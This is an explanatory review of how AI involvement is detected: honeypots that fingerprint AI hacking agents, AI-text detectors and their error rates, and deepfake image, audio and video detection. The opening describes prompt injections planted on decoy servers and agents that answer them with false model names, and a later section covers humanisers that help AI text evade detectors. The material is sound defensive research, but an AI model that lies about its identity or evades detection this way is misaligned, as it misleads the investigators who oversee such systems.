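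The honeypot can also miss agents, because it counts only those that read its messages and obey them. An agent that ignored the text would look like any other attack software, and one that chose its targets carefully might never visit. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, an earlier post by the project's researchers, argued from 7 potential agents that attackers were in the very early stages of adopting such tools. That was plausible at the time, but the honeypot may have missed others.

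Newer agents are also good at recognising planted instructions. In 30 runs across five models, Pasquini and colleagues used an injection to ask the models for their names and never got a true name. The agents often acted on the request but sent blank or false answers. All of them identified the text as a prompt injection during the attack, and in 12 of the 21 runs where the researchers could judge this fairly, the agent went on to call the server a trap.

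### Traps without an injection

Pasquini and colleagues had more success when they made identifying the model part of the agent's task. One decoy would not open a session until the visitor named the model it was using, as if the connection required it. In a direct comparison with the injection, this produced the true name in 14 of 15 runs. In a larger evaluation with 15 models, the researchers combined the declared names with patterns in the agents' writing and identified the right model about 90% of the time. Attackers can interfere by telling the agent to lie. Agents given a false name used it in 92% of runs, but the researchers could still identify the right model from the agents' writing in 77% of the runs where they lied.

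A named model isn't proof that a model was choosing the commands, since a person or a script can also type a name. Another trap provides more direct evidence. Some programs that run agents hide part of any password before the model sees it. Hermes Agent, for example, keeps the first six and last four characters of some kinds of credential and replaces the middle with dots. The decoy displays a complete credential. If the visitor tries to log in with the shortened version, dots included, something altered the text after it left the server and before it reached whoever chose the next command.

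A person reading the server's reply directly would have no reason to send those dots, but someone copying from an agent's screen might. Combined with other traces, such as how long a program waits before abandoning a slow command, this approach identified the correct program out of four in 92% of runs. Every attacker in those tests was an agent, so the tests did not measure how often the approach mistakes people or ordinary scripts for agents.

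## Detecting AI-written text

Researchers know more about detection error rates for text than for code or intrusions, because test material is easy to get. People wrote nearly everything published before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and a tester can have a model write a counterpart to any of it. Most detectors either measure how predictable a text is to a language model or learn the difference between human and AI writing from labelled examples.

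### Scoring predictability

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To score a text, a detector runs it through a model and records the probability of each token that actually came next. Perplexity summarises those probabilities for a text of *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. AI-written text usually has low perplexity because models tend to pick probable tokens. Human writing full of common words and stock phrases also has low perplexity, as does any famous text that the model memorised in training, so a detector can mistake either for AI-written text. It can also mistake AI-written text for human writing, because the detector doesn't have the prompt. A chatbot's story about a beekeeper on the Moon may look human because those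 words rarely occur together.

DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares a text with altered copies of itself. A second model replaces short passages, often dozens of times over, and the detector calculates:

score = log P(original) − average log P(altered copies)

Altering AI-written text usually makes it less probable under the model that wrote it, because the original wording was already close to the model's most probable output. Altering human text can raise or lower its probability, so a large drop points to AI.

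Binoculars, which Hans and colleagues published in 2024, uses two similar models to correct for unusual topics:

score = log perplexity / log cross-perplexity

Cross-perplexity measures how improbable one model finds the tokens that a second model would have chosen at the same points in the text. A story about a beekeeper on the Moon raises both perplexity and cross-perplexity, so their ratio stays low if a model wrote it.

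These methods don't need labelled examples, but they work best when the scoring model resembles the one that wrote the text, and investigators seldom know which model that was. *DetectZoo* (2026) compared detectors on news articles and versions written by six AI models. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a simple measure of predictability averaged 0.48 and a faster version of DetectGPT averaged 0.67. ImBD, which uses a scoring model trained on AI-written text, averaged 0.97.

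### Learning from examples

The other kind of detector is a classifier, a neural network that takes a text and returns a score between 0 and 1. Its developers show it many texts labelled "human" or "AI" and adjust it until it makes few mistakes. Like the code detectors, it may learn patterns specific to its dataset instead of differences between human and AI writing. For example, if most of the AI examples are essays, it may learn to label essays as AI.

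Pangram Labs trains its classifier on human texts, each paired with a closely matching AI text, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). The company also looks for human texts that the classifier mislabels as AI-written and retrains it on them.

Sources differ on how GPTZero, a rival detector, works. Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI systems, says it relies on perplexity and how much that varies within a text. *Policies Permitting LLM Use* describes it as a neural classifier and cites a 2026 paper by GPTZero's founders, so that description is probably more up to date. An expert who relies on a commercial detector may not be able to explain how it reached its result.

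### Choosing a threshold

A detector's user needs a threshold, a score above which a text counts as AI-written. Raising it reduces false positives but lets more AI text through. Jabarian and Imas (2025) measured this trade-off in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They took 1,992 human texts from before 2020, including novels, news stories, blogs, résumés and reviews, and had four models write a counterpart to each. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 4's texts that each detector missed at different caps on the false positive rate.

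| Highest false positive rate allowed | Pangram misses | Originality.ai misses | GPTZero misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 51.3% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.35% | 23.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.15% | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 0.05% | 0% | 2.9% |

At the loosest setting, a 10% cap on false positives, Originality.ai catches every AI-written text, but a flag is weaker evidence. The likelihood ratio is about 11, compared with about 140 at the 0.5% cap. GPTZero can't be adjusted this way because it scores nearly every text close to 0 or 1. Its false positive rate was 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so the only way to get below 0.5% was to flag nothing. The sample is too small to support the top row of the table, since one mistake in 1,992 texts is already 0.05%.

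Jabarian and Imas chose these thresholds using the same texts on which they counted the errors. An investigator has to choose a threshold beforehand, and its error rate may be higher on other texts. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set an open version of Pangram to flag 1% of human-written benchmark texts, then ran it on web pages from before 2022. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. If the detector catches 72% of AI text, as it did on one benchmark, the likelihood ratio of a flag falls from 72 to 16 on the English-only pages and to 2.5 on the bilingual ones. The errors clustered on particular websites, so page templates may have triggered the detector more than the writing did.

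### The early detectors

Much of the distrust of text detectors dates from 2023, when it was justified. OpenAI released a free classifier that January. In the company's own tests, it flagged 26% of AI-written text and 9% of human-written text, a likelihood ratio of about 3. OpenAI withdrew it in July because of its low accuracy.

The same year, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written. Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. The detectors made few mistakes on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The likely cause is that people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their text more predictable. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the wording of the TOEFL essays,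 the share flagged fell to about 12%.

In 2024 Dugan and colleagues published RAID, a benchmark of more than six million texts from 11 models, with 11 ways of disguising them. Many of the 12 detectors they tested failed on text that came from an unfamiliar model or had been altered slightly, for example by swapping letters for lookalikes from another alphabet. Some had very high false positive rates at their default settings.

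### Independent tests since 2025

The best commercial detectors have improved greatly since then. Besides Jabarian and Imas, the most useful independent test is Epoch AI's, which used detector versions from June 2026. Epoch collected 495 passages of about 500 words, written by 99 authors before ChatGPT's release. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote 297 passages from a simple prompt, and another 297 after reading five passages by an author and being told to imitate that author's style.

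| Test | Detector | False positives | Misses, ordinary prompt | Misses, imitated style |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold of 0.5 | Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | – |
| | GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | – |
| | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | – |
| Epoch AI, default settings | Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| | GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% | 11% |
| | Originality.ai | 3.8% | 0.3% | 18% |

Originality.ai's results changed the most between the two tests. In 2026 it missed far less AI-written text but wrongly flagged more human-written text, including 16 of the 165 passages of fiction. A lower threshold would produce this pattern, though the company may also have changed the detector.

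Finding no false positives in 495 passages puts the upper bound on the false positive rate at 0.6%, by the formula for a test without errors. The real bound is higher because each author contributed five passages. Larger samples of old text support a low rate for Pangram. Visokay and colleagues ran the commercial version, Pangram 4, on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged 2. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 from recent models and found no errors, but with only 200 human texts, the false positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

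Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, used the most realistic human writing. They ran detectors on real applications to an American master's programme, including three years of essays from before applicants could have used ChatGPT. GPTZero, which gave them free access to its software, wrongly gave its most confident "AI" verdict to 0.1% to 0.3% of these older essays, depending on the year. Pangram wrongly labelled at most 0.1% of them "AI".

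Both companies also have a "mixed" label for texts that are partly AI-written, and it is much less reliable. When Isley and colleagues counted it as a flag too, Pangram's false positive rate rose to between 1.4% and 2.8%. Each applicant submitted at least five essays, which raised the chance of at least one false flag. In the worst year, 11.9% of applicants had at least one essay wrongly labelled "AI" or "mixed", compared with 0.5% when only the "AI" label counted. Anyone who checks several texts by one person and acts on a single flag will face the same problem.

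Isley and colleagues found no sign that the detectors falsely flagged international applicants, or people who had taken English tests, more often than others. This is better evidence about bias than retesting detectors on Liang's essays, which have been public since 2023 and could be in a detector's training data. But people applying to a competitive American programme probably write better English than most non-native speakers. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, still lists high false positive rates for non-native writers among the field's main problems. Both findings may be right, because a forensic examiner could be using an older or cheaper detector than the ones Isley and colleagues tested.

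### Vendors' figures

*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.0041% and a miss rate of 0.34%. The claim in The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake per 24,000 documents* (2026) comes from the first figure. At the company's rate, about one of the 20,100 old web pages would be falsely flagged, and chance could easily explain two. But no independent test has been large enough to confirm the exact rate.

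Pangram's figures for the previous version are more useful because they separate genres. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports false positive rates of 0.02% on 62,971 pieces of English academic writing and 0.49% on 12,769 poems. It also reports no errors on Liang's 91 essays. That sample is too small to rule out a false positive rate of 3%, even if the detector had never seen the essays, and Masrour and colleagues warn that developers can easily train on public benchmarks.

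Originality.ai reports in *AI Studies* that its accuracy on text from GPT-5.6 Terra is 97% to 99%, depending on the product. These figures measure only sensitivity.

Vendors' tests of their rivals deserve the most suspicion. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) gave Originality.ai a false positive rate of 9.24% on Pangram's own benchmark. Jabarian and Imas measured 0.1% in 2025, and Epoch measured 3.8% in 2026. Updates to the detector and different test texts could explain the spread, but a buyer who saw only one of these figures would have been badly misled about the others.

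### Asking a chatbot

In May 2026 people accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Granta, the magazine that had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked. The accusation did not stand. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that asking a model would have worked just a few months later.

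Researchers gave general-purpose models one text at a time and asked who had written it. On 36,427 documents, the best models did about as well as the detector Pangram 4.1. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none. This isn't an independent test of Pangram, since two of the researchers, Bradley Emi and Jenna Russell, also worked on its technical report. The results for the general-purpose models are more persuasive, because Pangram gains nothing from a finding that its competitors are as good.

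Accuracy depends heavily on which chatbot is used. Claude Fable 5.2 got 94% right, while GPT-4o, from 2024, got 55% on a smaller sample. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), which used 1,000 human texts and the output of 15 models, found that older models also make different kinds of errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct labeled most texts human, while GPT-4o caught more AI text but wrongly flagged a comparatively large share of the human writing.

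Chatbots can also explain their answers, but an explanation may contain a bad argument. In 9.5% of its explanations for human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned that a date in the text put it before language models existed, although anyone can type an old date. When it argued this way about human texts that a model had rewritten, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%. However, changing the dates to 2026 hardly affected the strongest models' verdicts, so those verdicts usually didn't depend on the date.

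### What breaks detectors

**Short texts** contain less evidence. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on passages of under 50 words, some of which Originality.ai refused to score. Pangram wrongly flagged about 2% of short Amazon reviews and missed up to 22% of short AI-written news items, although the 22% seems to rest on only nine texts. Even these results may overstate the detectors' accuracy, since one of the paper's examples of a short AI text is a chatbot declining to make a joke, which is easy to recognise.

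**Humanisers** are programs that paraphrase AI text to get it past detectors. Jabarian and Imas put every AI text through one called StealthGPT. GPTZero then missed between 26% and 77%, depending on the genre and the model, and Originality.ai missed up to 21%. Pangram never missed more than 5%, and The Decoder reports the company's claim that Pangram 4 catches 98.8% of text from 13 humanisers. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), however, found that most of Pangram's high scores on AI-written academic text disappeared after humanising. The studies used different texts and versions, and developers of both detectors and humanisers keep adapting, so a detector's past results are a poor guide to how it will perform against newer humanisers. Humanising can also add details to a text. In one of Jabarian and Imas' examples, it added a "recent court loss" to a news story about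 a failed bill.

When Epoch had a model imitate an author from five sample passages, without special software, about a tenth of the output got past Pangram and GPTZero. Detection was weakest on scientific writing, where Pangram missed 25% of the imitated passages, including 16 of the 33 that Gemini wrote.

**Mixed drafting** raises a different problem, because people disagree about which texts should count as AI-written. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through a model as AI prose, including one set in which the model had typically changed 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only if the editing exceeds a threshold. In *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026), a model turned human texts into AI texts in stages. Gemini Flash's accuracy fell from 99.8% on the original news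 articles to 54% by the fourth stage. Visokay and colleagues' open version of Pangram flagged 94% of essays and scientific texts that people had written with a model, while Binoculars flagged only 34%.

**Unfamiliar genres and languages** affect both kinds of error. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that human medical writing full of specialised terms resembles machine text. On a set of non-English texts, Pangram 4 caught 71% of the AI-written ones, the open Pangram model 36% and Binoculars 15%. Those texts were written by models from 2023, so the rates may not hold for current models.

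New models alone seem to be less of a problem for detectors than they were when RAID came out. The leading detectors caught nearly everything that mid-2026 models wrote from a simple prompt. Detection now depends more on how someone used the model than on which model they used.

### Two detectors, one text

An investigator who runs two detectors can put more trust in their agreement if they tend to make different mistakes. On 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, Binoculars and the open Pangram model both flagged 5,278, about as many as the 5,422 expected by chance. Their false positives were practically independent, so requiring both flags cut the false positive rate to 0.3%. But the open model's misses were correlated with those of Pangram 4, which missed 36% of the AI texts the open model had missed and only 4% of those the open model had caught.

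Commercial detectors don't always agree either. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero with Pangram on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-written and 500 it had labelled human. The two disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labelled AI-written and GPTZero labelled human. Nobody knows which detector was right, because the newspapers rarely disclosed how the articles were written.

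### Human readers

Most people can't recognise AI writing. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) showed 4,600 participants short self-descriptions, such as dating profiles, and the participants did hardly better than chance at telling which were written by AI. They associated first-person pronouns and family topics with human authors, but models can easily produce both.

People who work with such texts do somewhat better. Isley and colleagues had five admissions officers rate up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. The officers' AUROC was 0.70. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One officer gave almost every essay the same rating. The study used GPTZero's labels as ground truth, so some of the officers' apparent mistakes may have been labeling errors.

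People who often use chatbots can do far better than guessing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) recruited five people who often used language models for writing and showed them 300 articles. The group's majority vote misclassified one article. An examiner's claim to recognise AI writing could therefore be true, but people's accuracy ranges from chance to near perfect, so only a test of that examiner would show it.

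### A limit on detection

Some researchers expected detection to become impossible as models improved. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) proved a limit that applies to every detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV is the total variation distance between AI text and human text. It is the largest gap that any possible rule could achieve between the share of AI texts it flags and the share of human texts it flags. It runs from 0, when the two kinds of text are statistically identical, to 1, when they never overlap. For a TV of 0.2:

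AUROC ≤ 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68

That is slightly worse than the admissions officers' result. The definition of TV also limits sensitivity, so with a TV of 0.2 and a false positive rate of 1%, no detector could catch more than 21% of AI texts.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't show how large TV is. A detector's results can set a lower bound on TV. Pangram caught at least 97% of the AI texts in Jabarian and Imas' test with no false positives, so TV must have been at least about 0.97 for those texts. Poor results are much weaker evidence about TV, because a better detector might exist. The limit could matter more for AI text that imitates a particular person or has been through a good paraphraser, the case Sadasivan and colleagues had in mind.

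Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) replied that the limit applies to single texts, and that detection recovers with enough texts from the same source. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of AI texts and 40% of human texts, and the two kinds of text differ in no other way. TV is then 0.2, and judging a single text by this phrase is nearly useless. But if investigators have 100 texts from one source and attribute them to AI when more than 50 contain the phrase, they will misclassify about 2% of human sources and 3% of AI sources.

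This requires 100 independent texts that all came from a model or all came from people. A hundred copies of one message count as one text. If a person wrote half of the 100 texts and a model wrote the rest, whether the set is AI-written has no yes-or-no answer.

### Phishing, ransom notes and propaganda

None of these evaluations used phishing emails or ransom notes, and both are difficult for detectors. A phishing email is often short and copies the standard phrases of a bank or delivery company. A ransom note is largely a list of instructions, which criminals may reuse from one victim to the next. Masrour and colleagues say Pangram is meant for long writing in complete sentences and is more prone to false positives on lists, instructions and templated text. Its 0.01% false positive rate on old web pages therefore may not apply to ransom notes. The rate for phishing emails and ransom notes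 would be fairly easy to measure, since security companies have kept examples from long before ChatGPT.

Good English alone is weak evidence that a language model wrote a text, because a criminal could have used a translation program or a fluent accomplice. If a gang member wrote a note in Russian and had a language model translate it, a detector could correctly flag the wording as AI-generated even though a person decided everything the note said.

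Detectors are better suited to propaganda. Articles on a fake news site are long enough to score, and a network of accounts may supply hundreds of posts, the situation Chakraborty and colleagues described. The investigator still has to show that the posts share a source and weren't copied from each other. Much propaganda is also written in languages other than English, in which detectors miss more AI-written text.

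Identifying which company's model wrote a text is possible for some companies but unreliable for the rest. In a study by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of the texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight developers, neither it nor Gemini 4 Argon got more than 35% right, and texts by the Chinese model Kimi K3 were usually mistaken for Claude's. An investigator who concludes from style that Claude wrote a message may therefore ask Anthropic for records that never existed.

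## Detecting generated images, audio and video

Unlike a text, a photograph or recording can carry traces of the device that captured it, so examiners can look for evidence of a camera or microphone as well as evidence of AI. Both kinds of trace weaken as people compress, copy and share a file, and people have often done all three before anyone disputes it.

### What examiners look for

The pixels in a camera's sensor differ slightly in how strongly they respond to light, so each sensor adds a faint fixed pattern to its photos. In a simple model:

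photo = scene × (1 + K) + random noise

To estimate the sensor's pattern, K, an examiner takes many photos from the camera, subtracts a smoothed copy from each, and averages what remains. The random noise mostly cancels out and the pattern stays. Finding the same pattern in a disputed photo is good evidence that this camera took it. If the pattern is missing, that is poor evidence of AI, because cropping, resizing or the phone's own processing can also disrupt it.

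Many image generators produce a compact description of a picture, then use a component called an autoencoder to expand it into pixels. This step often also leaves faint patterns. One test runs a suspect picture through the same autoencoder and measures how much it changes. A picture that the autoencoder produced usually changes less than a real photo.

Other signs are visible in the scene. A line drawn from a point on a shadow through the matching point on the object should lead back to the light source. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Saluting Scarred Veteran At Veterans Day Parade Is AI-Generated* (2026) pointed to drumsticks that disappeared and medals that merged into the veteran's uniform. In an altered video of a speech, the speaker's lips may stay open on "m", "b" or "p", which people pronounce with closed lips.

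Examiners check voice recordings using a spectrogram, a plot of the sound's energy at each frequency over time. Cloned speech may have unusually smooth high frequencies, abrupt joins or oddly placed breaths.

| Signal | Compression and screenshots | Calls and re-recording |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor pattern | Compression weakens it; a screenshot usually resizes the picture and breaks the match | Photographing a screen adds the second camera's pattern |
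| Generator's pixel patterns | Compression removes fine detail; resizing changes the spacing | The screen and second camera add patterns of their own |
| Light and anatomy | Mostly survive, but blur can create false errors | Mostly survive |
| Lip movement | Low frame rates hide brief lip closures | Delays on a video call put real lips out of step |
| Voice spectrum | Compression removes quiet and high sounds | A phone line removes high frequencies; a loudspeaker adds echo and noise |

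A traditional phone line carries only about 300 to 3,400 hertz, so any trace of cloning above that range is lost. Mobile phones also compress speech by modelling the voice and rebuilding it at the other end, which could make a real caller sound slightly synthetic. Re-recording can make fake material seem real. For example, if someone photographs an AI image on a screen, an examiner may correctly find that a camera took the photo but wrongly conclude that the scene was real.

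### Deepfake-Eval-2024

Most detectors combine such signals by learning from labelled examples, and many had near-perfect scores on academic test sets. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on material that had circulated online. They gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged in 2024 as possibly manipulated, either on social media or through the checking site TrueMedia.org. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. Seven labellers searched for original sources and fact-checks, then looked for signs of manipulation, such as lips out of step with the sound.

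The freely available detectors did little better than guessing on the new material. The AUROC of the audio detector AASIST fell from 1.00 on its original test data to 0.43. The best video detector fell from 0.96 to 0.63, and the image detector NPR fell from 0.98 to 0.53. Retraining on part of the new material helped a lot with audio and some video, which suggests that the original training data were much of the problem.

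The best commercial detectors did better. The paper's main results leave out their false positive rates, but these follow roughly from the figures it does give:

false positive rate = sensitivity × (1/precision − 1) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Precision is the share of flagged items that are fake. The share of all items that are fake, *p*, can be calculated from the accuracy.

| Best commercial detector | Accuracy | Fakes caught | Authentic items flagged (estimate) |
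|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Images | 82% | 71% | 1% |
| Audio | 89% | 84% | 7% |
| Video | 78% | 77% | 21% |

The audio detector was the most accurate overall, but a flag from the image detector was much stronger evidence of a fake. The audio result also overstates the detector's accuracy, because commercial detectors helped to determine some of the labels it was scored against. When the labellers couldn't tell from sources whether a recording was fake, they called it fake only if they heard signs of it and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

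Chandra and colleagues estimated that human analysts are at least 90% accurate. They based this on their labellers disagreeing on fewer than 10% of items, which doesn't rule out items where the labellers agreed on a wrong answer.

### Current images and video

Newer tests show the same gap. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 detection systems on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 real photographs of similar subjects. They accepted an image as AI-made only on documented evidence, such as the creator's admission or a comparison with the original, and used no detectors to choose images. False positive rates ranged from 1.4% to 49.5%. The table shows five of the systems, with the likelihood ratio of a flag from each.

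| System | AI images caught | Real photos flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PGC | 15.5% | 14.6% | 1.1 |
| FakeVLM | 66.5% | 49.5% | 1.3 |
| PE-518 | 22.8% | 1.7% | 13 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.3% | 3.1% | 18 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 38 |

PGC and PE-518 are dedicated image detectors, and FakeVLM is a language model trained to spot fake images. A flag from PGC is almost no evidence that an image is fake. PE-518 had averaged 95% accuracy on eight earlier benchmarks, with AI and real images weighted equally, but it scored 61% in this test, mostly because it missed fakes.

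The general-purpose models, Kimi and Gemini, did best, partly because they used information that isn't in the pixels. Kimi rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the grounds that the sign had survived. In 12 posts, cropping removed both evidence of AI, such as a generator's visible watermark, and the text making the claim. The general-purpose models' average detection rate on those posts fell by 45 percentage points. Knowledge of the news is useful for fact-checking, but it won't help with images of events that weren't in the news, such as a photo of a dented car sent to an insurer.

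A detector's false positive rate also depends on its training data. *SSAFE* (2026) tested versions of a detector trained on different image collections against real photos from recent smartphones and photo-sharing sites. One version wrongly flagged 1.7% of the real photos, and another flagged 70%. The version that flagged 70% also caught every image from the generator GPT-Image-1, so a test that used only AI images could have made it look excellent.

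Benchmarks can also be flawed. *Déjà VAE* (2026), a study of autoencoder traces, found that a widely used benchmark overstates performance on circulating images, and its researchers reported a metadata shortcut to the creators of the Chameleon benchmark. A detector can exploit such a shortcut by learning differences between the files rather than the pictures. In *REALIS* (2026), the average AUROC fell from 0.86 on ordinary test images to 0.74 on harder images from proprietary generators and 0.75 on harder images from open generators, so the secrecy of the commercial models doesn't explain much of the drop.

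Video detectors did even worse. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine video generators the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises. Seven conventional detectors had scored AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.99 on earlier public tests, but their averages on the new clips were between 0.44 and 0.57. Language models trained for the task caught 46% of the generated clips before the researchers simulated the effects of sharing on social media, and 1.4% afterward. At that rate, such a detector's failure to flag a clip copied from social media is almost no evidence that the clip is real.

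### Cloned voices

Published results for detecting cloned voices range from almost perfect to worse than guessing. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false positive rate equals the miss rate. In *RVCBench* (2026), the detector AASIST had an equal error rate of 0% for one speech generator and 57% for another (guessing would give 50%). The rate for a better detector, HuBERT-ECAPA, ranged from 1% to 29%. An examiner who doesn't know which generator made a recording can't tell which of these rates applies.

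*Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports three errors in 4,524 files and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Neural Defend sells the detector, but another company, Podonos, runs the leaderboard and keeps the correct labels private, which makes the result more credible than a vendor's own test. The result still applies only to recordings like those in the benchmark.

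Real calls may be quite different from test recordings. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that most research uses neutral, read speech and that most detectors need the complete recording. A scammer pretending to be a relative in trouble won't sound neutral, and the victim needs a warning before the call ends. Background music, which forgers often add, raised the miss rate of retrained audio detectors by 26% in Chandra and colleagues' tests.

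### Viewers and listeners

People's accuracy depends heavily on which examples the researchers choose. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people judged portraits from two generators available in mid-2025 and were right 85% of the time. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reanalysed the data and found that they called about 14% of the real photos AI-made. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, chose difficult pictures, and 165 people averaged 54% accuracy.

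In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), 87 viewers who judged whether videos were AI-generated were right 60% of the time and often mistook nature scenes for AI. Liang and colleagues' reviewers recognised 69% of clips from open generators as AI-made, but only 41% of those from Seedance 2.0, a commercial generator.

Listeners may be growing more suspicious of real recordings. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, had 1,768 people judge recordings in an online game and compared the results with those of a similar 2021 study. Listeners recognised 71% of fake recordings, down slightly from 73%, but wrongly called 36% of real ones fake, up from 27%. They were therefore about twice as likely to call a recording fake when it was fake as when it was real (a likelihood ratio of 2). Müller and Choong attribute the change to growing distrust of recorded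 speech. That is plausible, but the two studies used different real recordings, and the newer ones may have sounded stranger.

Recognising a voice is no more reliable. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, the typical participant judged a clone and a real recording of the same person to be the same speaker 83% of the time, compared with 11% for recordings of two different people with similar voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that experiments with unfamiliar voices may underestimate how well people do when they know the speaker well.

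How well people detect AI-generated images also depends on what the images show. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people identified 58% of AI images of everyday life but only 40% of those showing special scenarios. They mistook about 20% of real images for AI-generated ones in both categories.

### When authentic photos contain AI

Whether AI was involved is becoming a poor question to ask about a photo because, taken literally, the answer is yes for many photos of events that happened as shown. Phones merge several exposures, remove noise and sharpen detail, often with trained neural networks, before the owner sees the picture. Editing programs use generative models to remove a stranger or extend a background.

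In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested detectors on AI-edited images. They took 15 authentic images related to the Iran war and used AI tools to make two versions of each, one with better lighting and a blurred background, and one with a change that altered its meaning, such as a missile hitting a ship. The table shows how many images in each set of 15 the detectors called AI-generated.

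| Detector | Authentic | Lightly enhanced | Meaning altered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |

NewsGuard reports conflicting figures for Hive's last result. With only 15 images, a detector that produced no false positives in the test could still have a true false-positive rate as high as 18%.

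AI or Not appears excellent at distinguishing authentic images from altered ones, but its flags say little about whether an edit changed an image's meaning. It flags cosmetic edits almost as often as edits that change the meaning, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 15/13, or about 1.2, for that question. Detectors also differ in what they are designed to flag. ScamAI's co-founder told NewsGuard that his company's model counts even a light AI filter as manipulation, while Sightengine's founder said its basic model looks for fully generated or heavily edited images.

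A real photo that has been edited can look AI-generated. John Swinney, the leader of the Scottish National Party, shared a photo from a party event in which the writing on the signs was garbled, a familiar mark of AI. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* found agency photos of a very similar scene with clear writing. The party said it had edited the picture to make a sunlit billboard visible and that the people were real, but didn't say whether it had used AI. In October 2026, according to Full Fact (2026), a Google tool labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them denied this. Even if the label was correct, it wouldn't show whether AI had changed anything important.

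A more useful question is whether someone added, removed or altered the part of the picture that matters. In one of Yu and colleagues' cases, someone edited two parked vehicles out of a photo and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems both accepted the original and flagged the edited version. Comparing the two photos answers the question directly, and if the file has signed provenance data, that may list the edits.

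### The Netanyahu café video

In March 2026, during the Iran war, rumours spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. People claimed that a video of a press briefing was AI-generated because he had six fingers in it. On 15 March he posted a video from a Jerusalem café and showed his hands to the camera. Social media users ran the café video through Hive, which scored it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, also labelled it a deepfake.

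Experts' tools didn't all agree either. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that the detection company GetReal Security found no signs of AI in the video, while two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results. The human rights organisation WITNESS passed the video to three independent teams, who used detectors for lip-syncing, face swaps, unnatural motion and inconsistent pixels, among others. Some tools flagged the area around the coffee cup, but none of the three teams found significant evidence of manipulation.

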